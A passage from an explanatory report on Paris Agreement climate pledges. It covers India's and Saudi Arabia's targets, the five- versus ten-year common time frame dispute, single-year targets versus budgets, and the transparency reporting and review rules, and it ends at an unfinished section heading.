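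The final figure is less than a fifth of the first, and its weakest part is the estimate that people would have bought 80,000 of the cars without the policy. If the true number were 150,000, the saving would be only 30,000 tonnes, and if it were zero, the saving would be 120,000. An analyst can estimate this number from sales before the policy began, or from sales in a similar country without such a policy, but these methods often give different answers. National baseline forecasts have the same problem, though a forecast of car sales needs fewer assumptions. A government with fifty policies needs fifty such forecasts, and has to check each policy for overlap with the others.

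In 2014, the World Resources Institute published a standard for estimating the effects of individual policies, but the Paris rules don't require anyone to use it. The accounting guide by Blank and colleagues covers only emissions targets, so its steps don't apply to a country's renewable energy target, even if the country also has an emissions target.

### India's capacity target

India wants 60 per cent of its power capacity to be non-fossil by 2035. Capacity is the most that power stations can produce at any moment, and they rarely produce that much. Solar panels generate nothing at night, whereas a coal plant can run around the clock. The load factor is a station's average output as a share of its maximum. For a system of 100 gigawatts, with illustrative load factors of 22 per cent for non-fossil stations and 60 per cent for fossil ones, average output is:

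- non-fossil: 60 × 0.22 = 13.2 gigawatts
- fossil: 40 × 0.60 = 24 gigawatts

Non-fossil stations therefore produce 13.2 of 37.2 gigawatts, or about 35 per cent of the electricity. This share depends on the mix of stations, and would be 43 per cent if nuclear reactors and dams raised the non-fossil load factor to 30 per cent.

India's target of 60 per cent by the end of 2035 is also close to what it has already built. Financial Express reported that non-fossil sources made up 52.57 per cent of capacity in February 2026, which would supply about 29 per cent of electricity at the same load factors. The capacity share has risen by about three percentage points a year since it passed 40 per cent in late 2021, and needs to rise by only about three-quarters of a point a year to reach the target. Vibhuti Garg of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank, told the newspaper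 that the target falls short of both the pace of progress and the opportunity ahead.

An analyst who expected this growth to continue without the pledge would put the pledge's additional effect at or near zero. That estimate may be slightly too low, since congested power lines could slow the growth, and a target gives investors some assurance that the government won't change course.

A target for the non-fossil share of capacity doesn't limit fossil power either. India has about 500 gigawatts of capacity, of which some 237 are fossil. If the total doubled by 2035 and 60 per cent of it were non-fossil, India would meet its target with 400 gigawatts of fossil capacity. If fossil stations ran as much as they do now, they would burn about two-thirds more fuel in total.

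An analyst cannot add the savings from new solar parks to those from India's intensity target. When solar power replaces coal, emissions per unit of GDP fall, so the intensity target already includes those savings. The capacity target would require extra cuts only if it were harder to meet than the intensity target.

### India's forest target

India's forest target is in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but it isn't comparable with a limit on annual emissions because it is a cumulative total. The government promises a carbon sink of 3.5 to 4 billion tonnes through forest and tree cover by 2035, counting everything added since 2005. Climate Action Tracker interprets India's intensity target as limiting emissions in 2035 to 6.3 billion tonnes. Subtracting the forest total from that one year's emissions would make the country look more than halfway to net zero.

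To get a yearly figure, an analyst has to divide the additional carbon by the number of years. India had added 2.29 billion tonnes by 2021, according to Financial Express:

- 2005 to 2021: 2.29 billion ÷ 16 = 143 million tonnes a year
- 2021 to 2035, lower end: (3.5 − 2.29) billion ÷ 14 = 86 million tonnes a year
- 2021 to 2035, upper end: (4.0 − 2.29) billion ÷ 14 = 122 million tonnes a year

India could therefore meet the upper end even if its trees absorbed carbon more slowly than before. The yearly amount is also less than 2 per cent of the 6.3 billion tonnes.

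Some slowdown may be realistic, because ageing forests absorb less and suitable land for planting runs out. But the calculation so far credits the government with all the growth, including trees that would have grown anyway. India's forest survey also counts as forest any plot of at least one hectare with at least 10 per cent tree canopy, whatever its use, so orchards and commercial plantations can contribute to the target. An analyst trying to isolate the effect of policy would need to know which trees people planted because of it and whether those trees are likely to survive fire and felling.

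### Saudi Arabia's movable baseline

Saudi Arabia's pledge relies on the co-benefits of economic diversification and adaptation. Its *Second Nationally Determined Contribution* (2025) sets a target to "reduce, avoid, and remove" 335 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2040. The government calls this a 20.5 per cent increase on its previous pledge, which implies an earlier figure of 278 million tonnes. But the earlier pledge was for 2030, so the government has given itself ten more years to achieve an extra 57 million tonnes a year.

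Saudi Arabia measures the cut against a "dynamic baseline", for which its government describes two scenarios. In Scenario 1, the country relies on oil and gas exports and invests the income in sectors such as tourism, finance and renewable power. In Scenario 2, it uses more of its oil and gas at home to build up heavy industry, which raises its emissions. The pledge assumes Scenario 1, but the government also says it combined the two scenarios with different weights for its advance estimates. It does not publish the weights or an emissions figure for either scenario. The Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) calls the baseline "unspecified" and finds the pledge no better in quality than the previous one.

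Without the baseline, nobody can calculate the limit. If Saudi Arabia would otherwise emit 900 million tonnes in 2040, for example, the pledge allows 565 million. If more domestic industry raised the baseline to 1,200 million, the pledge would allow 865 million. Each extra tonne in the baseline raises the limit by one tonne, whereas under Mexico's 22 per cent target each extra tonne raised it by 0.78 tonnes.

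The government also makes the pledge conditional, though not on foreign finance. The pledge depends on continued economic growth, strong export revenue from oil and gas, and other countries' climate policies not placing a "disproportionate or abnormal burden" on the Saudi economy. Climate Action Tracker takes the last condition to refer to curbs on fossil fuels. On that reading, Saudi Arabia could abandon its pledge if other countries met theirs by using less oil and gas.

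As the Saudi government points out, oil burned at home adds to the country's emissions total but exported oil does not, because the inventory rules count emissions where they occur. But the buyer will normally burn the oil, so exporting a barrel instead of burning it at home lowers the national total without necessarily reducing world emissions. World emissions fall only to the extent that the exported oil replaces a dirtier fuel or leads another producer to sell less.

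Some of the measures are concrete enough to check. The government has put 57.5 gigawatts of renewable power out to tender, of which 12.3 gigawatts is already connected to the grid. If all 57.5 gigawatts ran at a load factor of 25 per cent and replaced generation that emits 0.6 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it would avoid about 76 million tonnes a year. A carbon capture hub at Jubail should store another 9 million tonnes a year from 2028. Together these come to about a quarter of the 335 million tonnes. The government doesn't say how much each measure contributes, so an outsider can't tell where it expects the remaining reductions to come from, or how much of this renewable power it already includes in the baseline.

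### What Annexes I and II require

The Katowice rules don't prescribe a method for assessing any of these pledges. A Party whose pledge falls outside the IPCC's methods only has to disclose its own, and the UNFCCC decision lists some further information for each type of pledge:

- For co-benefits, the Party describes the specific projects and explains how it has considered the economic and social consequences of climate policies.
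- For targets in other units, it gives the assumptions and methods behind them.
- For policies, it explains how it accounts for their implementation and tracks the progress that results.

No item requires the Party to estimate what would have happened without each policy, or to correct for overlap between its own targets. The duty to disclose still has some value because of the consistency rule in Annex II. If India published its rules for counting trees, for example, it would have to explain any later change to them.

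This works only if the Party discloses its method at the start, and Saudi Arabia mostly hasn't. Its second NDC is subject to the full rules. On the form, the government lists renewable energy and tree planting as components measured in other units, but says it will disclose the methods and conversions in later reports. For the baseline, it refers readers to the description of the two scenarios, which contains no figures for economic growth, oil production or emissions.

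### Verifying actions and comparing them

Supporters of action pledges can argue that actions are easier to verify than national emissions. Anyone can check whether a parliament has passed a law or a coal plant has closed. India's capacity figures appear within weeks, whereas a national inventory can take two years. Statisticians may also later revise the inventory as heavily as they revised Sweden's. A government also has more control over its actions than over its total emissions. South Korea's emissions, for example, fell in 2020 partly because of the pandemic. For a small island state with few statisticians, a list of actions may be the only pledge it can report on reliably.

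These advantages depend on how precisely the government describes the action. Inspectors can see whether Nepal has built a railway, but they can't tell whether a government has "promoted" electric cars enough. Even a well-defined action may have an unknown effect. India's capacity share is available to two decimal places, but it doesn't show how much coal the country burns.

Critics' objection that nobody can compare such pledges applies mainly to pledges in different units, such as a railway and a forest, which must first be converted into tonnes. Two countries' targets for gigawatts of solar power are easy to compare. The secretariat also compares policies without converting them, by checking pledges against a common list of options for cutting emissions. In its UNFCCC addendum on domestic measures, half of the 64 Parties reported measures on solar energy for their 2030 targets, but only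 14 per cent reported measures to reduce methane from oil and gas. These counts show which options governments neglect but not how much they will do, because a Party with one small solar programme counts the same as a Party with three large ones.

An action pledge can be good evidence of whether a government keeps its word, but its effect on world emissions is hard to judge without an estimate in tonnes. The government is usually best placed to make that estimate, because it knows what it plans to build and which of its policies overlap. Even a poor country can do this for some of its targets. In its second pledge, of December 2020, Nepal promised that electric vehicles would make up 90 per cent of private passenger vehicle sales by 2030. It estimated that its vehicle sales targets would lower transport emissions in 2030 from about 3.6 to 2.6 million tonnes. Other analysts may dispute the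 forecast behind those figures, but they can use them as a starting point.

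## Setting a common period for pledges: five years or ten

Any figure in tonnes, such as Nepal's estimate for transport emissions, applies to a particular year, and analysts can compare two pledges directly only if both apply to the same year. Suppose two countries each emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020. One pledges to emit 80 million in 2025, and the other 70 million in 2030. The first plans to cut faster, by 4 million tonnes a year instead of 3 million. If it stops cutting in 2025, it will emit more than the second country in 2030. If it continues at the same pace, it will emit less, at 60 million tonnes. Its pledge doesn't cover the years after 2025, so analysts have to guess what it will do.

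Saudi Arabia's latest pledge causes this problem because its target is for 2040, while most other countries have chosen 2035. Drawing a straight line between its 2030 and 2040 pledges gives about 307 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2035, but the government has promised nothing for that year.

Most pledges in the previous round ended in the same year, although no rule required it. According to the UNFCCC, 93 per cent of Parties had pledges running to 2030 as of September 2024, and the rest had chosen 2025, 2035, 2040 or 2050. Start dates varied more. About 54 per cent of Parties gave 1 January 2021, 29 per cent had started in or before 2020, and 6 per cent gave 2022.

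### Renewal, length and target years

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires governments to renew their pledges every five years, but it left open how long each pledge should run. A government could therefore renew every five years and still write ten-year pledges.

The length of a pledge affects how much a government must do at each renewal. Under the decision that accompanied the Agreement, which Oxford Climate Policy quotes, Parties with pledges up to 2025 were asked to file new ones by 2020. Parties with pledges up to 2030 could meet the same deadline by refiling or updating their existing pledge. A government with a ten-year pledge could therefore pass one renewal date without setting a target for a later year.

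Whether a target covers one year or several is a separate matter. A single-year target for 2035 limits emissions in 2035 only, whereas a multi-year target limits the total over a period such as 2031 to 2035. The Katowice rules let each Party choose either kind but require it to state which it has chosen.

Negotiators did not agree on what "common time frame" meant. Oxford Climate Policy's *Common Time Frames* identifies a procedural reading, in which the term refers to timetables for filing and updating pledges. Under that reading, Parties could file pledges on the same schedule but with different end years, which would do little to make the pledges comparable.

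### The dispute from Paris to Glasgow

Article 4.10 of the Agreement required the CMA to consider common time frames at its first session, which ended in Katowice in 2018. A draft backed by major emerging economies would have delayed their start until 2041, according to BusinessGreen's *Global alignment of climate plans pushed to 2041 in UN draft*. The Parties agreed to apply common time frames to pledges implemented from 2031 onwards but could not agree on a length, and they failed again in Madrid a year later.

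WRI's *1.1. Technical Details* lists the main options as five years, ten years, or a choice between the two. Russia and Japan wanted ten years and vulnerable countries wanted five, according to Climate Home News' *Common time frames*. Climate Action Network's *Uncommon Time Frames*, a campaign newsletter from the 2021 Glasgow conference, lists small island states, the least developed countries, the African countries and a group of Latin American countries among the supporters of five years.

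Supporters of five-year pledges worried mainly that longer ones would lock in low ambition. A government that sets a 2040 target in 2025 has to guess what solar panels and batteries will cost fifteen years later, and if it guesses too high, its target will be too easy. It may raise the target at any time, but it has to defend that decision at home when nothing obliges it to act. This argument is stronger in a fast-changing field, so cycle length would matter even more for AI pledges.

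Five-year periods also fit the global stocktake. C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025) describes this review as central to the Agreement's "ambition cycle", because each government is meant to use the results in its next pledge. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and the second is due in 2028. A country that set a 2040 target in 2025 could respond to the second stocktake only by reopening that target, while a country on five-year periods would be writing a new one anyway.

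The argument for ten years was that it made planning easier. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, and a company deciding whether to build one wants to know the rules for as long as possible. Some governments also set their domestic targets ten years apart. The European Union has targets for 2030 and 2040, and its environment ministers did not state a preference for five-year pledges until October 2021, weeks before the Glasgow conference. Oxford Climate Policy's *But the Ambition Cycle is still in need of completion*, written by a campaigner for the five-year option, notes that almost 80 per cent of the first pledges filed by 2020 ran for ten years, so adopting five years would require most governments to change their practice.

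Governments file their pledges well before the period begins, which weakens the planning argument for ten-year periods. A five-year pledge for 2031 to 2035, filed in 2025, gives companies ten years' notice of the 2035 target. The conflict between five-year periods and domestic law is manageable, since the EU could derive a range for 2035 from its targets for other years.

Letting each government choose between five and ten years would have respected its freedom to write its own pledge. But ClimaTalk's *The Paris Agreement* argues that it would have encouraged free-riding, because the least ambitious governments could pick ten years and avoid raising their targets every five. It adds that a single length would also suit carbon trading, because countries would settle their trades over the same periods. The free-riding argument depends on each new target being much stronger than the last, and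 India's target for 2035 was not much stronger than its previous one.

A "5+5" formula was an attempt to satisfy both sides. In 2025, a government would file a firm target for 2035 and a provisional one for 2040. In 2030, it would confirm or raise the 2040 target and add a provisional one for 2045. Companies would know the targets fifteen years ahead, and the government would still have to review each provisional target before it became final.

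Brazil's first pledge, made in 2015, was similar. It set a cut of 37 per cent by 2025 and a provisional cut of 43 per cent by 2030. Brazil confirmed the 2030 figure in 2020, even though it had raised its estimate of base-year emissions, so the same percentage cut allowed more emissions. This is only one case, but it suggests that a provisional number can become the default.

Climate Action Network's *A Time Frame For Ambition* (2021) reported on 10 November that ministers from Switzerland and Rwanda, who led the talks on a common period at Glasgow, had cut nine options to two. In a joint statement that week, China and the United States said they would each file a 2035 pledge in 2025. A five-year period then looked almost certain, until a new text late on Thursday offered countries an opt-out.

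### What decision 6/CMA.3 settled

In decision 6/CMA.3, the Parties encouraged one another to file a pledge in 2025 ending in 2035, a pledge in 2030 ending in 2040, and so on every five years. The decision contains no ten-year option, so the five-year side got its calendar, but in weak language. According to slides by ecbi, a training programme for climate negotiators, advocates had proposed that the CMA "requests" Parties to file on this schedule. The decision only "encourages" them to do so, and it reaffirms that pledges are nationally determined.

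Under the Katowice decision, Parties "shall apply" common time frames from 2031, but the later decision that defined those time frames only encourages Parties to use them. Someone could argue that Saudi Arabia's 2040 target breaks the first decision, but the Saudi government can reply that the second leaves it free to choose its own time frame.

The Glasgow decision also sets only end dates. It doesn't specify when a pledge must begin or whether its target must cover more than one year, so two Parties can follow it exactly and still make pledges that differ in both respects.

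### The 2025–2026 round

Most Parties that have filed new pledges have used the 2035 end date, although it is voluntary. As of June 2025, 23 of the 28 Parties that had filed had targets for 2035, according to UNFCCC (2025). By March 2026, more than 130 countries had filed, and IEA found that the "vast majority" had set targets for 2035. UNDP's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026) counts only economy-wide emissions targets, and reports that over 75 per cent (at least 97) of the 128 Parties that had filed by the end of 2025 had one for 2035. Some of the others may also have 2035 targets, because the count excludes Parties whose target covers only the power sector, for example.

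Some of this agreement probably had little to do with the Glasgow decision. Most earlier pledges ended in 2030, so a government that had to file a new pledge in 2025 would naturally have considered 2035. Without the decision, though, more governments used to ten-year periods might have chosen 2040.

Governments were much worse at filing on time. Their pledges were due by 10 February 2025, nine months before that year's conference in Belém, Brazil. Most had not filed when C2ES's *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025) appeared in August. The table shows the count from June 2025 onward, out of 195 Parties in 2025 and 194 in 2026, after the United States left.

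| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Share of all Parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | 28 | 14% | UNFCCC |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% | UNFCCC |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 66% | UNDP |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 79% | Business Standard |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 | 84% | UNFCCC |

At least 167 Parties, or 86 per cent, were therefore more than four months late. About two-thirds of Parties met the looser standard in the Glasgow decision, which refers only to filing "in 2025". Around 30 had still not filed 21 months after the deadline.

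The jump at the end of 2025 is also partly due to how filings are counted. UNDP records 53 Parties filing in November, but 28 of them were the EU and its members, which share one pledge. More than 50 other Parties were expected to file at the Belém conference but postponed until 2026, for what UNDP calls political and operational reasons.

Late filing defeats the purpose of the deadline, which was set nine months before the conference to give the secretariat time to add up the pledges and other governments time to question them. The secretariat published its report on 28 October 2025 with only 64 pledges, and warned that it could not draw wide-ranging global conclusions from them. According to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers*, another 49 Parties had filed by 9 November, the day before the conference opened, which left too little time for anyone to examine their pledges properly.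 A common end date still helps analysts compare the pledges later, but it puts little pressure on a government that files after the conference.

### Two countries with the same 2035 target

Two pledges with the same end date, both submitted on time, can still lead to very different total emissions if their targets cover only a single year. In this invented example, countries A and B each emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 and pledge to emit no more than 70 million in 2035. A cuts steadily, while B makes most of its cuts near the end.

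| Year | Country A (million tonnes) | Country B (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 94 | 100 |
| 2032 | 88 | 100 |
| 2033 | 82 | 95 |
| 2034 | 76 | 85 |
| 2035 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 410 | 450 |

Both countries meet their targets, but B emits 40 million tonnes more, or about 10 per cent. If these are tonnes of CO2, which accumulates in the atmosphere, the extra emissions cause lasting warming.

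With a multi-year budget of 410 million tonnes, B would break its pledge. It would have emitted 380 million by the end of 2034, leaving only 30 million for 2035, when it planned to emit 70 million. To keep the pledge, it would have to start cutting sooner or pay for 40 million tonnes of cuts abroad. The Kyoto Protocol's five-year budgets worked this way.

A budget also makes luck less important. If a recession or a mild winter lowers emissions by 7 million tonnes in 2035, that is 10 per cent of the single-year target but less than 2 per cent of the budget. With a single-year target, one unusual year could let a government meet the target even though its underlying emissions are too high, or make it miss the target after a decade of steady work.

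Carbon trading complicates single-year targets. Suppose B buys 10 million tonnes of foreign cuts in each of the five years. If it could count all 50 million against its 2035 target, it could emit 120 million tonnes that year and still report 70 million. The trading rules adopted at Glasgow are meant to prevent this. A country with a single-year target must either count only the yearly average of what it buys, which here is 10 million tonnes, or set out a multi-year emissions path or budget.

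Budgets also have drawbacks. A government needs reliable inventory data for every year, not just the last, and a drought early in the period can cut hydropower and raise emissions, leaving fewer tonnes for later years. For an intensity target like India's, the budget would change with each year's GDP.

A budget alone also doesn't ensure that emissions are falling when the period ends. A country could emit 82 million tonnes in each of the five years, stay within its budget of 410 million, and end the period emitting 12 million tonnes a year more than A. Australia's 2022 pledge avoided this gap by combining a 43 per cent cut from 2005 levels for 2030 with an emissions budget for 2021 to 2030.

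## Tracking progress with indicators each country chooses

Other governments can't tell from a pledge alone if a country is on course to meet its target, whether the target covers one year or five. They rely instead on the biennial transparency report, which each Party files with its emissions inventory and an account of its progress. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024 and the second are due by 31 December 2026, though the least developed countries and small island states may file when they choose.

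The rules for these reports are in decision 18/CMA.1, which the Parties adopted at Katowice alongside the information rules. Because the reporting rules had to work for a limit in tonnes, a ratio to GDP and a promise to build a railway, the negotiators let each Party choose its own indicator, the quantity it will use to show progress. Each Party must report on its indicator until the target year.

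### The procedure in paragraphs 64 to 79

1. The Party describes its pledge (paragraph 64), including the type of target, the target year, the reference point, the sectors and gases covered, and any plan to trade emission reductions.
2. It chooses at least one indicator (paragraphs 65 and 66). The indicator must be relevant to the pledge but may be a number or a description. The examples in the decision include net emissions, emissions intensity, hectares of new forest and the share of renewable energy.
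3. It gives the indicator's starting value, and updates that value when it recalculates its inventory (paragraph 67).
4. It gives the latest value for each reporting year in the pledge's period (paragraph 68).
5. It compares the latest value with the starting value (paragraph 69).
6. In the first report that covers the target year, it says whether it has met the target (paragraph 70).

Under paragraphs 71 to 76, the Party also explains its definitions and methods, how each indicator relates to the pledge, and how it has avoided double counting. Paragraphs 77 to 79 cover the format and add some items for pledges based on co-benefits.

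The fifth step only requires a Party to compare its latest value with its starting value, so the Party doesn't have to say what that value should be by now. A Party halfway through its pledge period can therefore report progress without saying whether it is fast enough.

The sixth step comes late. The first reports were due at the end of 2024 and contained data up to 2022. On the same schedule, governments will use reports due at the end of 2032 to say whether they met their 2030 targets. Developing countries that need more time may use data that is a year older, which could delay their answer until the end of 2034. In each case, the government is the first to judge whether it met its own target.

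### Two completed summaries

The Party puts these figures in a structured summary. Belhouane (2024) explains in *General Guidance Document on Reporting and Tracking under the ETF* that the summary has four tables. Three cover the indicators, definitions and methods, and the fourth contains the numbers.

The table below simplifies the fourth table and applies it to an intensity target and a non-greenhouse-gas target. China's figures are based on its first transparency report, with its 2005 carbon intensity set at 100. India's are from public capacity statistics.

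| Entry | China's carbon intensity target | India's power capacity target |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Energy-related CO2 per unit of GDP, in constant prices | Non-fossil share of power capacity |
| Starting value | 100 in 2005 | Not applicable |
| Latest value | 49.1 in 2021 | 52.57% in February 2026 |
| Target | Below 35 in 2030 | About 50% in 2030 |
| Result so far | 78% of the required cut | Target reached |

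India has no starting value because its target is a fixed level, so the only useful comparison is with the target itself.

Both columns are easy to check, but they count from 2005, so China's fast early progress hides its recent slowdown. China had made 78 per cent of its cut when 64 per cent of the time from 2005 to 2030 had passed, and about 85 per cent by 2025, when 80 per cent of the time had passed. To meet its target, its intensity would still have to fall by about 5 per cent a year until 2030, almost twice the rate of the previous five years.

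India's column has a different weakness. It tracks a share of capacity, which passed 50 per cent in mid-2025, about five years early, but it doesn't show how much coal the country burns. Readers would have to look for that elsewhere in India's report.

### Corresponding adjustments

Countries that trade emission reductions must each make one more entry, and the pair of entries is called a corresponding adjustment. Suppose a country builds solar parks that lower its emissions from 110 to 100 million tonnes, and sells the cut of 10 million to another country that also emits 100 million. The seller must add the 10 million tonnes back to its total, and the buyer subtracts them from its own.

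| | Actual emissions (million tonnes) | Counted towards the pledge, with the adjustment | Counted if the seller doesn't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Buyer | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 190 |

In the last column, both countries count the same cut, which is what negotiators usually mean by double counting. Double counting also breaks another accounting principle, "environmental integrity". The Katowice decisions don't define that term, but Blank and colleagues suggest it could mean that actual emissions are no higher than what countries account for. Without the seller's adjustment, actual emissions are 10 million tonnes higher.

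The adjustment works only if both countries can record the trade in the same unit. A seller with an intensity target can add the tonnes to its emissions before dividing by GDP. But a country can't add tonnes to a percentage of power capacity. The trading rules adopted at Glasgow allow units other than tonnes if they fit the pledges of both countries, so two governments with renewable electricity targets could trade megawatt-hours. If the buyer's target is in tonnes, however, the seller has to account for the sale in tonnes too, even if its own pledge has no target in tonnes.

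A country with several targets can also sell a project's emission cuts and still count the project toward one of those targets without breaking the adjustment rule. If India sold the emission cuts from a solar park, it would add those tonnes back to its emissions when measuring its intensity target, but the park would still raise its share of non-fossil capacity. This is defensible because the capacity target doesn't commit India to cutting any number of tonnes. But an analyst who converts that target into tonnes would have to leave the park out.

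These entries have mattered little so far. Only two Parties reported transfers in the first round, according to the UNFCCC's first synthesis of transparency reports, *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025). Other Parties said their projects were still at an early stage.

### Expert review

After a Party files its report, a team of experts nominated by governments reviews it. The team checks whether the report follows the rules and considers how the Party is carrying out its pledge. If the emissions in the progress table differ from those in the inventory, for example, the team can ask why. The team issues a "recommendation" when a Party has not met a binding requirement, and an "encouragement" when it offers advice that the Party is free to ignore.

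Paragraph 149 of the decision bars reviewers from making political judgments or assessing whether a pledge, its description or its indicators are adequate or appropriate. They also may not assess whether a country's domestic policies are adequate, or question a developing country's decision to use the "flexibility" provisions, which relax some requirements for governments with limited capacity. This last restriction affects many reports, because 47 of the 66 developing countries in the 2025 synthesis used at least one such provision, according to the UNFCCC.

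Three pledges already in force or on file show where the line falls:

- A review team can confirm India's 52.57 per cent, but may not say that the share of electricity generated would be a better indicator.
- If China's next report uses the new measure of carbon intensity, the team can ask it to explain the change and to recalculate the 2005 value. It may not say that the old measure suited the pledge better.
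- If Saudi Arabia keeps leaving its baseline without figures, the team can recommend that it publish them. If the figures then look far too high, saying so would probably count as judging the pledge.

Governments understandably wanted these limits, since they had insisted on writing their own pledges and few would have agreed to let foreign experts grade them. EnviroNews Nigeria lists the principles of the review as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty". Under these principles, a government has less reason to hide bad data, because admitting a gap leads to advice instead of a penalty. But the limits also mean that the people who know a report best can't say publicly that its main indicator is poor.

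### Questions from other governments

In the next stage, officially called "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", other governments question the Party. They first send written questions, which the Party is expected to answer before a working group session. At the session, the Party's officials present its progress and take further questions, with observers in the room.

Diplomats have more freedom than the reviewers, because the list of prohibited judgments applies only to the expert teams. A delegate could ask India why it tracks capacity instead of generation, and the answer would be on the public record. But the session, like the review, has to be non-confrontational, and it ends without a verdict. Governments that expect questions about their own reports may also prefer to question others gently.

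Belhouane notes that the Agreement's compliance committee may become involved if a report contains inconsistencies. But it needs the country's consent to take up such a case, and it can't examine the content of the pledge. If a government doesn't file a required report, the committee can act without its consent but still can't impose a penalty.

By November 2026, expert teams had completed 112 reviews and other governments had questioned 80 Parties, according to the UNFCCC draft decision. Many Parties will therefore be finishing their second report before being questioned about their first.

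### The first round of reports

The same draft counts 140 first reports, from about 72 per cent of the Parties. Only 101 had arrived by 15 April 2025, the cut-off for the first synthesis. Some of the countries that had not reported had no deadline.

The 2025 synthesis assessed 79 Parties that produce about 75 per cent of world emissions, counting the EU and its members as one Party. These Parties chose 248 indicators. Sixty chose one each, and the other 19 chose between 2 and 37, averaging about ten. Parties usually tracked emissions targets with indicators such as total net emissions or emissions compared with a forecast. For other targets, they chose quantities such as forest area, wind and solar capacity, and how much fossil fuel vehicles use.

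Twenty of the 79 Parties left out the table that compares the indicator's values, or submitted it blank. The secretariat searched the text of their reports for the missing figures but did not use outside sources. For 11 Parties, it could not assess progress at all, because values for the indicator or its starting point were missing or inconsistent. Others gave data for only one year, so the secretariat could not identify a trend.

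Governments were only partly at fault for this. C2ES reports that some Parties found paragraphs of the rules ambiguous or even contradictory, and that the secretariat's reporting software arrived late. It was finished only in 2024, the year the reports were due.

The main finding was that 50 of the 79 Parties had made progress, but the test for progress depended on the type of target.

| Type of target | What counted as progress | Parties | Progress | Mixed or no progress | Not assessable |
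|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Emissions below the forecast | 28 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Cut from a base year | Emissions closer to the target | 23 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Fixed emissions level | Emissions closer to the target, or already below it | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensity | Intensity closer to the target, or already below it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emissions budget | Budget used no faster than time passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
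| Net zero | Carbon neutrality maintained | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policies or co-benefits | Measures moving ahead | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Several targets | Improvement on every indicator assessed | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 79 | 50 | 18 | 11 |

Countries passed on every baseline target that the secretariat could assess, compared with 15 of 22 targets to cut emissions from a base year. A country with a baseline target passes if its emissions are below a forecast that it wrote itself and that assumes little or no climate policy, so better policies seem unlikely to explain the difference. Türkiye's first forecast, for instance, was too high, so its emissions could stay below it without any new policy. According to the synthesis, baseline targets usually allow emissions to rise.

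The three countries with emissions budgets faced the strictest test. Two of them failed because the share of their budget they had used was slightly larger than the share of the budget period that had passed. A country with a base-year target passes if its emissions have fallen at all, even if it would take decades to reach the target at that rate.

The years covered by the reports also distort the results. Most contained data for 2021 and 2022, when economies were recovering from the pandemic. Some Parties probably moved away from their targets because output was returning to normal, and two years of data are too few to distinguish a recovery from a longer trend.

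The 2026 synthesis, which WAM summarised, draws on reports from 137 Parties that produce about 85 per cent of world emissions. It counted 61 Parties making progress, up from 50 in the first synthesis. Because both syntheses assessed 2020 to 2022, the increase reflects additional reports rather than faster emissions cuts.

### Can countries choose flattering indicators?

Governments can choose a single easy indicator, and the rules give them a reason to, because each additional indicator is another chance of a poor result. In the 2025 synthesis, 8 of the 12 Parties with several targets had mixed results. Some of them may be doing more than a country that reports a single easy success, but the secretariat's count doesn't reflect that.

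Still, most governments have less choice of indicator than the rules appear to give them. Of the 79 Parties, 65 had only emissions-based targets, and a government that has promised to cut its emissions by 40 per cent can hardly track anything but emissions. It makes the important choice earlier, when it writes the target. India, for example, tracks its capacity share because it pledged one. A rule against flattering indicators would therefore change little unless it also limited the kinds of pledge a country may make.

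The best protection against a flattering indicator is the emissions inventory that each Party must file with its report, whatever it has pledged. The inventory is in tonnes and follows the IPCC's methods. In the 2025 synthesis, emissions from 105 Parties, excluding land use, rose by 4 per cent between 2020 and 2021, from 38.5 to 40.1 billion tonnes. Much of the rise was due to the recovery from the pandemic, but the progress count alone would not have shown the rise at all. Anyone can check a single country the same way, by comparing its chosen indicator with its total emissions.

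Self-chosen indicators therefore make a country's claims checkable, provided it fills in the table. A government that reports reaching 52.57 per cent can't later claim it reported 60. But other governments can use the indicators to check only the claim that government chose to make. Without the inventory, they would have no independent measure of whether that claim mattered, which would be a serious problem in a field that has no equivalent of the tonne.

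### The review due by 2028

The Parties must review these rules, and update them where appropriate, no later than 2028. The mandate sets no starting date. In a March 2026 discussion paper, C2ES urges governments to agree on one soon. It recommends focusing on clarifications that make reports more consistent without reopening old political disputes. If the Parties can't agree on changes, the current rules stay in force.

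A useful clarification would require each Party with a numerical target to report two percentages: the share of the target it has achieved and the share of the pledge period that has passed. Both should be measured from the start of the period, so that earlier progress does not hide a slowdown. For baseline targets, the Party could also report the change in its actual emissions. This would need no new data and would leave each government free to choose its own indicator. Some would still object, because a country that has achieved 10 per cent of its target halfway through the period would have to publish both numbers.

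Letting reviewers judge the indicators would be a larger step and would reopen the dispute that C2ES wants to avoid. A compromise might let them say whether an indicator measures what the pledge promises, but not whether the pledge is ambitious enough. The indicator for India's capacity target would pass that test, so the compromise would catch mismatched indicators but not weak pledges.

The Parties will revise the rules before almost any government has had to say whether it met its 2030 target. C2ES treats the climate conference at the end of 2028 as the effective deadline for the review, and the third round of reports, due that December, will contain data only up to about 2026.

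## Adding unlike pledges into a global estimate

Counting the countries that have moved towards their own targets doesn't show where world emissions are heading. The UN climate secretariat estimates the world total each year in its synthesis report on pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does the same in its *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares the pledges with the cuts that the temperature goals require. Anyone making such an estimate has to convert every pledge into tonnes and fill in the numbers that governments left out.

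### From separate pledges to one total

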